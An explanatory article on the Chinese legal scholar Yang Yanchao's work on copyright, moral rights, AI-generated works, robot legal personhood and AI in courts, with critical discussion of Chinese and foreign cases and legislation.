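# Yang Yanchao: from copyright scholarship to robot and AI law

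## Who is Yang Yanchao, and what has Yang worked on?

Yang Yanchao (杨延超) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes on intellectual property, the legal position of robots and artificial intelligence in the courts. Yang works at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy. Yang first worked on copyright, publishing a book in 2007 on the personal rights that authors have in their works, and published a book on robot law in 2019. Since then Yang has kept returning to the problem that lawmakers wrote the rules on authorship and trials with human authors and judges in mind, but programs now do part of the work of both.

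Yang is a research fellow (研究员) at the Institute of Law, director of a research centre on science, technology and law, and a professor at the University of CASS, according to an author's note in Yang's *人工知能と知的財産権の変革* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Intellectual Property Rights"). The article appeared in Japanese in *Hikaku Hōgaku* (比較法学), the comparative law journal of Waseda University in Tokyo. Yang (2024), *Sora影视创作模式引发的版权变革与应对*, a Chinese article on copyright and AI-made film, also lists the Institute and the centre as Yang's affiliations.

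Like Yang, Wang Yi holds posts at both the Institute, as an editor, and the university, as an associate professor in the law school. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), Wang Yi describes China's rules on AI as scattered across separate branches of law and calls for a single AI statute. This helps explain why Yang's work covers several areas, since anyone who wants to know how Chinese law treats a robot has to look in copyright law, patent law and court procedure. Universities have recently begun to treat the area as a separate subject. In November 2026 the University of Science and Technology Beijing opened a school of science and technology law, the first institution in China for teaching and research in that field, according to 人民网's *科技越跑越快 法治如何接棒* (2026), a report on the website of the *People's Daily*.

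### The legal ideas behind the work

*知识产权基础知识*, a teaching primer from the Yanshan University library, defines intellectual property as intangible property produced by creative mental work. Patents cover inventions, trademarks cover the signs buyers use to recognise a firm's goods, and copyright covers works such as books, pictures, music and films.

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea and leaves the idea itself free for everyone. In *著作权侵权面面观* (2023), a lecture on copyright infringement, Lei Ruohan of Sichuan University's intellectual property service illustrates the distinction with two old poems. Li Bai lifts his head to look at the bright moon, then lowers it and thinks of home. Du Fu writes that the dew turns white from tonight and that the moon is brighter over his native place. Both poems express homesickness on a moonlit night, but their words have almost nothing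 in common. If the poems were new, each poet could stop other people from copying his lines, but not from writing about the moon and home.

A work must also be original before copyright protects it. Yang explains that Chinese copyright law excludes plagiarised text and commonplace wording. Patent law requires an invention to be new, inventive and useful. Such tests are easy to apply when a person wrote or built something, and harder when a machine made many of the choices. Yang gives the example of a smartphone camera, which sets the focus, adjusts the colours and smooths the skin of the people in the picture. A person still points the phone, and the existing tests must now be used more often to decide how much of the result is that person's own.

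Copyright includes financial rights, which let authors earn money by selling or licensing their work, and personal ones, called moral rights (精神权利). Yang names four moral rights: to put one's name to a work, to alter it, to decide on its publication, and to keep it intact against distortion. A novelist who has sold the film rights to a book may still care about seeing her name in the credits and about what the director does to the ending. It is much less clear what a program could have at stake. Yang's speciality in 2007 bears on AI here, because rights based on an author's personality seem odd when the maker of the work has no personality to protect.

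All of this rests on the idea of a legal subject, which is anyone or anything the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties. The novelist is a subject, while the novel is an object, a thing over which subjects have rights. Subjects need not be human. A company has no body or mind, but it can own a building, sign a contract and sue because lawmakers found it practical to treat it as if it were a person. Lawyers call such an entity a fictitious legal subject. Robots are currently objects that somebody owns, like the novel or the building, and Yang has taken an interest in whether they could become legal subjects in the way companies did.

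Yang uses "robot" more broadly than English usually does, for any AI system that acts or produces something, with or without a body. One of Yang's examples is DABUS, an AI system that came up with two inventions. Another is FILE, a program that Yang's laboratory taught to draft lawyers' opinions in intellectual property cases. Yang reports this work in *司法裁判における人工知能の応用に関する法理分析* ("A Jurisprudential Analysis of the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Adjudication"), an earlier article in the same Waseda journal.

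### Why a copyright scholar turned to robots

Yang thinks AI does not fit the traditional view that a machine is a tool whose output belongs to the person behind it, because an AI system learns and makes its own decisions. Its developer knows the algorithm in detail, but the output also depends on a large amount of training data, and the developer cannot fully control or understand what the system will make. If Yang is right, copyright lawyers can no longer take for granted who the author is, which is the first question they have to answer.

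Courts and patent offices were already considering the question when Yang wrote the article on intellectual property. Stephen Thaler, an AI specialist in Missouri, had built DABUS with a team and applied for patents on its two inventions: a fractal-shaped drinks container that artificial limbs and robot arms can lift easily, and a signal light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. The applications failed in Britain, the European Union and the United States, but South Africa's patent office accepted them on 28 July 2021, with DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the patent holder.

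Chinese judges had disagreed as well. Yang compares two judgments, both with case numbers from 2019. In a dispute between the technology company Tencent and a Shanghai firm, the court found copyright in the work at issue. But in a dispute between the Beijing law firm Feilin and the search company Baidu, the appeal court held that a work made by AI has no copyright.

Yang was also writing when much of Chinese legal scholarship was turning to AI. Wang Liming's *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* (2018), an article on AI and civil law published while China was drafting its civil code, lists intellectual property among the areas due for adjustment, along with personality rights, data protection and liability for harm. Scholars of criminal law were even more active, and Liu Yanhong's *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019) describes an explosive growth of AI papers in that field from 2017 on, suggesting that the Chinese government's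 national plan for AI may have set it off. Liu was scathing about many of these papers, arguing that they simply attached "AI" to "law" at random and then solved problems that did not exist.

There are two reasons to think Yang's 2019 book on robot law was more than a part of that wave. By 2019, the question of who owns machine-made works had led to real lawsuits, unlike the question of robots' criminal liability. Yang also seems to have started early. In a footnote to the article on courts, which cites nothing dated later than August 2019, Yang writes that the laboratory had already spent more than ten years on legal AI. That work would have begun within a few years of the book on moral rights, well before the national plan. Yang is the only source for this date, and the footnote does not describe what the laboratory did in those first years.

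Yang credits Zhang Baosheng, who wrote a book on legal reasoning in 2000, with introducing the terms "robot judge" and "robot lawyer" to Chinese scholarship. Yang adds that the AI of the time was not good enough to be trusted with a trial.

### The publications in order

Yang's main works on authors' rights, robots and AI are two books and three articles.

- *作品精神权利论* ("On Moral Rights in Works"), Law Press, 2007. This is the book on the personal side of copyright.
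- *机器人法* ("Robot Law"), Law Press, 2019. The subtitle promises to build a new order for humanity's future, and the book ranges from how programs learn from legal data to the secrecy of algorithms.
- The Waseda article on courts, in volume 54, number 1 of *Hikaku Hōgaku*, which Yang finished no earlier than August 2019. It asks how far AI can help with the problems of the courts and where the boundary between human and machine should lie.
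- The Waseda article on intellectual property, in volume 56, number 1, which Yang finished no earlier than the end of July 2021. In it Yang predicts how AI will change the holders of intellectual property rights, the things those rights cover and the ways in which owners enforce them.
- The article on Sora, OpenAI's video-generating model, in the second issue of *China Copyright* (中国版权) for 2024. Yang takes up authorship, originality and ownership again, now for films that people make together with a large model, and adds the length of protection and fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.

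Six of the thirty-three footnotes in the article on courts cite *Robot Law*. Yang draws on the book there for the account of machine learning, for the distinction between problems that suit an algorithm and problems that do not, and for the complaint that nobody outside the manufacturer can see how a legal robot reaches its result. The article on intellectual property never cites *Robot Law*, but it uses Yang's copyright scholarship from some fourteen years earlier. It cites the 2007 book for the presumption that the person whose name is on a work is its author, and Yang extends this presumption to an AI system that signs what it has made.

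FILE connects the two interests in practice. Yang's laboratory began its experiments in legal writing with lawyers' opinions and got the program to draft them for intellectual property disputes, the field Yang knew best. Yang says such disputes suit the technology because they are similar enough for a program to find the pattern, whereas every homicide has its own background and motive.

Both Waseda articles come from a joint Japanese and Chinese symposium and are short, at fourteen and twelve pages. They cover many topics for their length, some of them thinly. For instance, Yang reports the outcomes of the two conflicting Chinese judgments but not the judges' reasons, so a reader cannot tell whether the courts disagreed about the law or were considering different facts. Much of the article on intellectual property is also prediction. Yang is open about this, and writes in the conclusion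 that the predictions hold only for an age of "weak" AI, meaning systems that handle particular tasks. If machines one day reason across many fields and make value judgments with something like human feeling, Yang expects that lawyers may have to rewrite the concept of intellectual property.

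## How did Yang's work on authors' rights lead to AI?

Two claims from Yang's 2007 book, *On Moral Rights in Works*, appear in later scholarship. In *数字时代保护作品完整权的功能更代及存废思考* (2023), Yi Ling, a law professor at Central South University, writes that most scholars trace authors' rights to the French Revolution and the revolutionaries' belief in natural rights, and cites page 37 of Yang's book as an example. The second claim, on page 17, is the presumption that whoever signed a work is its author. Yang extended this presumption to AI in the Waseda article on intellectual property.

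The French history explains why authors have moral rights. *作者精神权利在著作权法中的优越地位*, by Yu Xiubao (2014) of a county court in Zhejiang, describes how these rights developed over the following century under Kant's influence. On this view, a work carries something of its author's personality, so the author keeps some say over it even after selling it. The presumption about signatures does not depend on this theory. It spares writers having to prove in court that they wrote their own books, and it works equally well for an author who put nothing personal into the work. Yang could therefore extend it to machines, since a program can put a name on a picture without having natural rights.

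In the Waseda article, Yang predicts that AI will make intellectual property more like ordinary property. Authors have had to rely on the law because they cannot physically keep others away from a poem as they could from a bicycle. Yang thinks AI lets owners control and price their works directly, and expects this to change the nature of the right, how certain it is, how owners protect it and how courts value it.

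### From personality to property

Yang calls intellectual property a "dual" right, because it protects both economic interests and personality, and predicts that it will become a "unitary" right centred on property. Even old works that nobody uses any more gain a new use as AI training data. AI output mixes traces of so many people that Yang doubts anyone could pick out what each person contributed, which makes the personality that moral rights were meant to protect hard to find.

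Yang then explains each moral right in terms of property. A signature shows where a work comes from, much as holding an umbrella suggests that you own it. On this reading, the presumption about signatures can cover a robot. The rights over alteration, publication and integrity keep the work in a fixed form, and Yang derives them from an owner's freedom to do as they like with their property.

The step from signature to authorship is the weak part of Yang's argument. A zoo can put a chimpanzee's name on a painting that the chimpanzee made, but a court would still need a separate reason to treat the chimpanzee as an author. The presumption helps to settle who made something, but not who can be an author. For that, Yang needs the further idea of the robot as a fictitious legal subject.

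Yang also seems to keep more of the personal side of authors' rights than the prediction allows. Elsewhere in the article, Yang objects to giving developers the rights to what their systems write, because the public would mistake technical skill for literary talent. This objection makes sense only if readers still learn something about a person from the name on a work.

Yi Ling also thinks moral rights are turning into property, but argues mainly from changes in how people create. Many online authors want others to copy and rework what they make. A digital map expresses little of its maker's feelings, and the company that paid for it has to keep updating it, which is harder if the person who drew it can object to changes. Yi would eventually abolish the right of integrity. Authors could still sue if a distortion of their work damaged their reputation. Otherwise, they could rely on the right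 of adaptation if the changes produced a new work, and on the right of reproduction or another economic right if they did not. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires countries to protect integrity, so Yi wants courts to move in this direction first and legislators to delete the right later.

Yang's proposal would let the owner of a work keep its form fixed, while Yi's would let someone who buys the adaptation rights change the work freely unless the contract says otherwise. Yi's argument is good for maps but weaker for novels. Zhang Muye sued China Film and others over changes made in the film *九层妖塔*, and the appeal court held that an adaptation may change the original only within necessary limits. Under Yi's rule, a writer who forgot to negotiate such limits could complain only about lost reputation.

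Chinese practice has so far preserved the personal side of copyright. The China chapter of Chambers' legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), by the law firm Haiwen & Partners, describes moral rights as belonging to human authors, who can use them against AI output that copies and distorts their work. Personal interests have also become more prominent outside copyright. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on AI disputes that prohibit making recognisable digital copies of other people's faces or voices without consent, Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports. The court also prohibited the unauthorised digital "resurrection" of the dead, according to *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026).

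This fits a prediction that differs from Yang's. In *From Movable Type Printing to Artificial Intelligence*, a scholar at Peking University's law school argues that moral rights in copyright are declining, but that authors' personal interests will last and come under the general civil law on personality. The comparison is loose because a cloned voice is not a work, but it suggests that AI may move the protection of personality to another area of law without weakening it.

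### From a presumed right to a definite one

Unlike the owner of a bicycle, the owner of a patent or trademark can lose the right if a challenger persuades the authorities to cancel it. Yang calls such rights "presumed" and attributes their uncertainty to a lack of information. An examiner sees only part of what already exists, and the procedure for opposing a trademark lets the public point out what the examiner missed. Yang expects AI to be better than people at judging whether an invention is new and inventive. Patent offices would then reject poor applications at the start, and granted rights would become relatively "definite".

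Better searches would surely prevent some mistakes, but owners also lose rights for reasons that no search could reveal. Yang's footnote on trademark cancellation cites an article about marks that have gone unused for three years. Even an examiner who knew every existing mark could not know at registration whether the owner would use the new one.

AI may also make it harder to search for earlier inventions. Chambers notes that some commentators worry that masses of machine-made material could distort these searches. For now, Chinese patent examiners may use AI as an aid, but they still judge whether an invention would be obvious to a hypothetical skilled person.

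### From legal to technical protection

Lawmakers can strengthen intellectual property by protecting more kinds of work, making infringement easier to establish, raising damages or prosecuting more offenders. Yang points out that an owner still has to pay for evidence, a trial and enforcement of the judgment, and may decide suing is not worth the trouble. Technical protection avoids much of this cost. Yang gives the example of WeChat's publishing platform, where software can check an article for copying and block it before anyone reads it. Other systems open a work only to paying users and control how long they can use it.

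Yang also recommends blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. An author can store a short digital fingerprint of a file there and later show that the file has not changed. China's top court has accepted such evidence. Yang thinks blockchain can also help to establish originality, but this claim goes too far. The fingerprint proves only that someone had the file on a certain date, and a thief could register a stolen manuscript before its author does.

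According to Yang, technology has made it impossible to copy a work without the owner's consent. AI has since provided a good counterexample, as owners who could not prevent the copying of their pictures have gone to court. In 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court considered the use of pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television hero, to train an image model. Chambers explains that the court indicated such training may be fair use if developers use the pictures to extract patterns and do not harm the owner's normal business. In a later case about a character called Medusa, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court held that putting protected images into a model for training does not necessarily infringe the right of reproduction, but that liability may follow if the model then produces copies.

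### Can competition law replace the balance of interests?

Yang expects technical protection to change the main task of intellectual property law from balancing interests to preventing monopoly. The article gives this only a sentence, so the reasoning here is a reconstruction. Copyright law balances the interests of owners and the public by limiting what owners can forbid. These limits work well while owners depend on courts, because a judge can refuse to help an owner who asks for too much. An owner with a good digital lock doesn't need a court's help, so the state would have to restrain the owner's power directly, and the usual tool for that in a market is competition law.

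Yang concedes elsewhere in the article that ordinary people will find it harder to rely on fair use once owners can control and price every use, yet writes in the conclusion that competition law will reliably protect the public interest. These claims are hard to reconcile. Suppose a student wants to copy a few pages of an obscure novel for private study, a purpose that Chinese copyright law allows. Fair use protects the student regardless of the publisher's size, but if a small publisher has locked the file, the student cannot copy the pages. Competition law is unlikely to help because the publisher does not dominate any market.

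Competition law would be more useful against a platform that controlled most of a country's music and refused to license it, so it could supplement the balance of interests, but would be a poor replacement for it. A duty on owners to open their locks for permitted uses would address the student's problem more directly, but Yang does not propose one.

### From discretion to a calculated sum

The loss from copyright infringement is much harder to price than a broken window, so Chinese law lets judges set damages up to a fixed limit, which the amended Copyright Law raised to five million yuan. Yang worries that judges award different amounts in similar cases.

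Yang's solution is a model that calculates damages from data on sales and on the number, seriousness and effects of the infringements, and from the awards in the most similar past cases. The judge may correct the result but must give reasons, with fuller reasons for a major correction. This would probably make awards more consistent, but it may not make them more accurate, because the past awards come from the same discretion that Yang distrusts. If judges have usually awarded too little for stolen photographs, the model's figures will be too low as well, and a judge who wants to award more will have to justify it.

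### Subtracting the machine's contribution

This leaves open how much credit a person deserves for a work made with AI. Yang observes that AI can replace skill. Someone who cannot draw can now describe a picture and get a good one, so the person adds mostly imagination, which existing law does not measure separately. Yang proposes a rule of "algorithm deduction" (アルゴリズム控除法), which subtracts the AI algorithm's contribution from the finished invention and treats the rest as the human contribution. A larger human contribution makes a stronger case for protection. Yang words the rule for inventions but introduces it in a discussion that also covers copyright.

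Suppose a designer asks an image model for a lighthouse in a storm and gets a competent picture. She then asks it to turn the beam of light into a flock of birds, rejects forty versions and keeps one. If an assessor gives the finished poster 100 points for creativity and the first picture 70, deducting the 70 leaves the designer with 30.

Suppose the assessor also scores her instructions alone, without a picture, and gives them 10. The other 20 points exist only because her instructions and the model's drawing were combined. Yang's rule does not determine who should get them.

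Yang also does not explain where the points would come from or how many a person needs for protection. A person's share would depend on which model is used for comparison. If next year's model draws a better lighthouse from the same short request, it might earn 85 points, and the designer's share of an equally good poster would fall to 15 even though she had done the same work.

The rule also fits copyright less well than patents. After the deduction, the designer of the poster is left largely with the idea of a beam made of birds, and copyright does not protect ideas. It does protect the lines and colours, but those came mostly from the model. A patent, by contrast, can protect a technical solution no matter who draws the diagram.

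### What Chinese courts look for

Yang contrasts two Chinese courts, one that granted protection in Tencent v. Shanghai Yingxun and one that refused it in Feilin v. Baidu, a dispute over the right to be named as author. Courts have since focused on the human contribution, which might allow both results if people had shaped one work much more than the other. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court found in Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun, a case about an AI-generated picture, that a person who chooses, arranges and repeatedly revises the instructions to a model can contribute enough for copyright. According to the National Law Review, the rule from the Beijing court's cases is that the author is the person who enters the prompts, but these decisions may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court designates them as typical cases.

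By 2026 the courts had become stricter about proof. According to Chambers, they want to see how a claimant changed the prompts, settings and intermediate versions, and whether those choices shaped the final expression. Entering a short description and accepting the first result is not enough. Claimants who kept no records cannot make up for it by using similar prompts to produce a similar picture during the trial.

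Yang and the courts agree that the human contribution should decide the matter, but the courts look for it directly instead of subtracting the model's share. Their approach is easier to apply because a judge can examine the designer's forty drafts without estimating what the model would have drawn on its own.

The demand for records also conflicts with two of Yang's predictions. An author's name on a picture used to be strong evidence in court, and Yang wanted to extend that advantage to robots. Now people who claim copyright in AI-assisted pictures may have to show how they made them as well. Copyright in these pictures has also become less certain, because a court can refuse to protect even a registered work.

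Chinese courts have refused copyright in prompts that consist mainly of ideas and instructions, although the same prompts can help prove authorship of a picture. Cao Jie, vice president of the Shanghai High People's Court, called prompts the "starting point" of AI creation in City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*. Patent law is clearer. Since January 2026, the Chinese patent office's guidelines have barred listing an AI system as an inventor and have recognized a person as one only if they made a substantive creative contribution.

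The guidelines that the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026 left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright and whether training on protected works infringes it, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* also describes both questions as unsettled. Courts therefore continue to decide case by case. This will be harder with AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and leave fewer human choices to point to. Chambers reports no known representative published case on works made with such agents.

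### The article on Sora

Yang returned to joint creation in 2024 with the article on Sora. In the abstract, Yang calls for a new balance between protecting individuals' interests and promoting technology. Yang thinks copyright law should keep rewarding creation while also protecting the public and cultural diversity. This is a change from the Waseda article, where the balance of interests was to give way to competition law. Yang also says lawmakers should reconsider fair use, much of which Yang had earlier expected ordinary people to lose.

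In the article, Yang also considers how long protection should last. Copyright usually runs for a number of years after the author's death, which works poorly if a program made much of the film, because programs do not die. Yang is more cautious about the remedy here than in the Waseda article, and wants reform to wait for thorough research and broad agreement in society.

Ding, a law professor at Renmin University, proposes a more definite trade-off (2024). If AI companies may train on protected works without permission, Ding would put the resulting AI works in the public domain, with some protection from unfair competition law and a special right outside copyright. If the companies need permission, Ding would give them economic rights in the output. Chinese courts have so far leaned towards a combination that Ding's scheme rules out, being fairly lenient about training while also letting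 users claim copyright in what the models make.

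## Does Yang think a robot should be a legal subject?

Yang discusses legal status in the later article on intellectual property, suggesting that the law might treat an AI system as the owner of what it makes, much as it treats a company as the owner of a building. The passages of *Robot Law* that Yang cites in the earlier article on courts do not concern the status, rights or liability of robots.

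Yang hints at an answer in the article on courts, writing that robots have gone far beyond the role of tools but that people could accept only other people as holders of the power to judge. A robot could therefore be more than a tool without having every power a person has. In the later article, Yang considers only one such power, the ownership of intellectual property.

### Who owns a work that AI makes alone?

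Yang's rule of algorithm deduction applies to works that people and machines make together. When an AI system makes the decisions itself, there is no human share to measure, and Yang considers three possible owners: the system's developer, the owners of the material it learned from, and the system itself.

Yang thinks people who favour the developer confuse an AI system, in which the developer does have rights, with a poem the system writes, which the developer does not fully control. Yang's worry that the public would mistake technical skill for literary talent also counts against favouring the developer.

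These are good reasons to deny that the developer wrote the poem, but weaker ones to deny that the developer owns it. Someone who plants an apple tree owns the apples without deciding how each one grows. The law could give the developer the financial rights but not the right to be named as author, which would also prevent the confusion about talent.

Yang credits the second theory with paying more attention to how machines learn, since the training material strongly affects the style of the output. But the developer's algorithm affects it too, and there may be too many owners to count. If a model learned from ten million poems, a publisher who wanted to print one new poem would have to find the owners of all ten million. Yang considers the number of owners the more important objection. It is a convincing objection to giving them ownership, though a fund could still pay the poets without making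 them owners of the new poem.

Yang leaves out the person who owns or uses the AI system. In the article *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护*, Shi Guanbin, a law professor at Hainan University, argues that robots' works can have copyright whether or not robots are legal subjects. The law could treat the robot's owner as creating the work indirectly, through a machine the owner controls. Or perhaps nobody should own the work, which was the result in Feilin v. Baidu. Yang's objections to the developer and the training owners therefore do not leave the robot as the only candidate.

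### The robot as a kind of company

Yang says only that the third theory deserves further study. Legislators already treat companies as fictitious legal subjects, and Yang thinks a similar fiction for AI would mainly solve the problem of dividing the benefits.

Yang expects three benefits from letting an AI system own the copyright in its work: clear dealings with outsiders, clear relations among the people behind the system, and a separation between the system's reputation and its developer's. Suppose a film studio wants to use a tune that a music system composed on its own. If the system owns the copyright, the studio can sign one contract with the system's agent without worrying about rival claims. The developer, the investors and the agent can settle their shares among themselves under known rules. The film's credits name the system, so nobody mistakes the developer for the composer.

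In the conclusion, Yang imagines robots applying for intellectual property rights and their agents exercising those rights for them. Like the article's other predictions, this one assumes weak AI. That assumption fits the argument, because companies are legal subjects and have no minds either. Yang does not claim that robots are conscious or deserve rights for their own sake.

An ordinary company could already provide much of this. The developer and investors could set one up, agree on their shares and have it license the tune to the studio. They would still need a rule giving their company copyright in the tune, but Yang's proposal needs a similar rule for the robot. Naming the robot as owner also doesn't explain why the tune should have copyright at all. Copyright is supposed to encourage authors, and a program will compose without encouragement. Yang would need to argue that investors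 require the incentive, which the article doesn't do.

The benefit to reputation does not require a new legal subject either, because a duty to label machine-made works would also keep the public from admiring the wrong person. This benefit is already hard to reconcile with Yang's prediction that moral rights will turn into property.

The agent also needs more explanation, because Yang does not say who would appoint it. A company's directors answer to its members, who can replace them, but a weak AI system has no wishes that an agent could follow or betray, so its agent would in practice serve whoever made the appointment.

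### What happened to DABUS?

Yang's main example of a machine that creates by itself is DABUS, Stephen Thaler's AI system. South Africa granted a patent that names DABUS as the inventor, but Thaler holds it. In the future Yang imagines, the robot would hold the right and a person would exercise it. The patent is weak evidence that a machine can be credited with an invention without owning the rights to it, because the South African office checks an application's formalities and does not examine whether the invention is new or inventive.

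Thaler later also lost in the higher courts of the United States and Britain. In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be human. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (2023). It also rejected Thaler's argument that owning DABUS entitled him to its inventions, so the reasoning about the apple tree fails for British patents. China's patent office now bars AI inventors as well.

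Under these decisions, Yang's robot could not get its patent in those countries unless lawmakers changed the rules. But the decisions do not refute Yang, because the judges were interpreting existing statutes, and the British court said it was not deciding whether machine-made inventions ought to be patentable. A legislature could still create a fictitious inventor, as legislatures once created companies.

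### Who pays when a robot causes harm?

The comparison with companies helps more with dividing income than with compensating victims. Suppose the music system's tune copies an older song. If the system is a separate legal subject, the older song's composer may have to sue the system, which has no money unless somebody has given it some. Yang does not require the robot to have capital or insurance, and does not say when the developer or agent would have to pay instead. In the article on courts, Yang predicts that much of product liability will become liability for algorithms, but does not say who would be liable.

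Yang's footnote for the third theory cites a draft report to the European Commission on civil law rules for robots. Guo Shaofei's *“电子人”法律主体论* ("On the Electronic Person as a Legal Subject", 2018) describes the resolution that the European Parliament adopted from this draft in February 2017. In it, Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced autonomous robots, so that they could compensate for damage they cause. Yang applies the idea to ownership but does not take up the duty to compensate.

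In *人工智能民事主体资格论* (2019), an article on whether AI can be a subject in civil law, Shi proposes compulsory insurance that would work like a company's registered capital and give the robot a fund to pay from. In the article on robots' works, Shi adds that the owner would hold the robot's earnings on its behalf, and that victims could claim those earnings once the insurance had run out, so the composer of the older song would have money to collect. But Shi sees no urgent need for robots to become legal subjects while existing law can still handle the problems.

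### The Chinese debate on AI personhood

Chinese scholars had set out the main positions before Yang finished the article on intellectual property. Guo goes much further than Yang and wants the law to recognise "electronic persons" as a general category alongside human beings and companies. It would include software as well as machines with bodies, but not cash machines, which only follow fixed steps. Guo argues that even weak AI is autonomous enough that the law should stop treating it as a mere object.

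Guo supports this with examples from several countries. Japan entered Paro, a robotic baby seal that keeps old people company, in a family register in 2010, with its inventor as the father. In 2016 the US road safety agency told Google that the software in a self-driving car could count as its "driver". Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. Guo admits that such cases are rare and that some are only proposals. They are also weak precedents for legal personality. A regulator can, for example, call software a driver to interpret a safety standard without giving it rights such as owning property.

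Feng Jie (2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, argues that robots cannot and should not be legal subjects. Feng uses "strong AI" to mean systems that learn their own rules from examples. Yang would count these as weak AI, so the two are discussing much the same machines.

Feng thinks a legal subject must be able to understand rights and duties and act on them. A chimpanzee that gets hit for stealing a banana learns that stealing has bad results, but not that it is wrong. Feng thinks a robot is similar because it can adjust its behaviour to rewards and penalties without grasping that it ought to do anything. Companies pass the test because people act for them. When a director signs a lease, the law attributes the signature to the company, and the company's members enjoy the benefits and bear the costs. According to Feng, a robot has no members and nobody to represent it.

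Yang's agent would represent the robot, at least in selling licences. Requiring a legal subject to understand its duties is also too strict, because a newborn baby is a legal subject without understanding any duty, and its parents act for it. But the baby has interests of its own, which the law has a reason to protect. There is no such reason to protect a robot under weak AI, so the case for making it a legal subject has to rest on what people would gain.

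Feng's argument about harm is harder to answer. The owner, manufacturer or user can pay the victim, set up a compensation fund or be required by law to buy insurance, all without the robot being a legal subject. Making it one could even help people avoid paying. Feng compares this to a pet owner who sets aside a small sum as a dog's "own" property and tells the person it bit to claim only from that. A robot's owner could try the same thing.

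Other scholars would grant legal personality more sparingly. *论机器人的法律人格* (2018), an article from Shanghai University's law school, comes close to Yang's position. It proposes keeping AI as an object in principle and treating it as a subject, by legal fiction, in particular situations. In *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* (2018), Sun Zhanli of Guangdong University of Finance and Economics expects robots to become subjects of copyright before they gain any wider personality. But under Sun's scheme the benefits would in effect go to the public domain, and fictitious personality might come only with strong AI. Yang wants fictitious personality earlier, and wants it to let identifiable people share the proceeds.

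*人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探*, a more recent defence of legal fiction in a journal of the Beijing Institute of Technology, addresses more of the questions Yang leaves open. Like Yang, it bases the fiction on human interests, but it adds rules for creating and ending an AI subject, supervising it, giving it property and assigning liability. With a supervisor and property, an AI subject would resemble a company more than Yang's robot does. It would also be more expensive to run, which makes it more important to show that an ordinary company could not serve the same purpose.

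Pan Weijiang, dean of the law school at Beihang University, agrees with Yang that legal subjects need not be human. In a speech that the *Beijing News* (新京报) reported in November 2026, Pan said that the concept mainly serves to decide who is responsible and has no necessary connection with intelligence. Pan considers AI personhood premature and would treat AI as an object covered by product liability, with stricter rules for riskier systems. Yang wants a fictitious subject mainly to divide benefits, while Pan would judge it by whether it helps to assign responsibility. By Pan's standard, Yang's version is incomplete, because it gives the music system's tune an owner without making clear who has to pay for the copied song.

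### Where does Chinese legislation stand?

The Chinese government once seemed open to treating AI as a legal subject. According to Guo, the State Council's AI plan of July 2017 called for clarifying AI's status as a legal subject and the related rights, duties and responsibilities. Scholars later wrote complete drafts of an AI law, but in 2024 they still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules, as Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024) show in *人工智能法*.

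China is now preparing a comprehensive AI law. In its 2026 legislative plan, published on 11 May, the State Council called for faster work on a law for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, put the subject on its preparatory list, which means drafters are working on it but the committee has set no date to consider it. Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow at Yang's institute, explained these plans to *Legal Daily* (法治日报) in July. He wants lawmakers to clarify the liability of those who develop, provide and use AI, all of whom are already legal subjects.

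Zhi also favours solving particular problems first and passing a single statute when conditions are ripe. Local governments are trying out rules in the meantime, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the news magazine 瞭望, describes their work as preparation for later regulation. The *Beijing News* reported that Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice was still calling for progress on AI legislation at the start of November.

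AI agents may raise the question of legal status again in a more practical form. 陈 (2026), in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*, reports that Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, wants a basic AI law soon and better rules for identifying, authorising, recording and controlling what agents do. Identifying an agent need not make it a legal subject. Registration could help an injured person find the company that runs the agent, just as a number plate helps the police find a car's owner.

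## Which parts of judging does Yang give to machines?

In the Waseda article on courts, Yang proposes leaving feelings and fact-finding to human judges and giving machines most of the work of applying the law. The article starts from the problem that Chinese courts had too many cases and too few judges.

Two reforms had made the shortage worse. From May 2015, courts had to register every case that met the legal conditions instead of screening cases first. They registered 1.1327 million cases that month, 29% more than a year earlier, and administrative cases more than tripled. Meanwhile, a quota system cut the number of judges from over 210,000 to about 120,000 by July 2017. Figures from the first month of a reform are a poor guide to the long run, but the pressure has lasted. Chinese courts had to handle 37.486 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, and the Supreme People's Court's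 work report of March 2026 still lists the shortage of judges among their problems.

Yang cares about speed mainly because delay is itself unfair. A worker who waits two years for unpaid wages is harmed by the delay even if she wins her case. Faster courts could therefore be fairer, as long as the machines don't make the judgments worse.

### What the laboratory tried

After teaching FILE to draft lawyers' opinions, Yang's laboratory moved on to judgments and trained a program on many past cases. The program did fairly well on traffic violations and intellectual property, but Yang admits its results on homicide were less than ideal.

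The program also had to give reasons, since Yang does not regard a judgment without reasons as just. For criminal cases, the laboratory built its model on the four elements of a crime in Chinese legal theory: the offender, the interest harmed, the offender's state of mind, and the act with its consequences. The program tied each element to the facts of the case. Yang says it could do this reliably once it had learned from earlier cases of the same kind.

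Yang gives no sample sizes or accuracy rates, and does not say who assessed the program's drafts or by what standard. The results are plausible, but they show little more than that the laboratory found some kinds of case easier than others.

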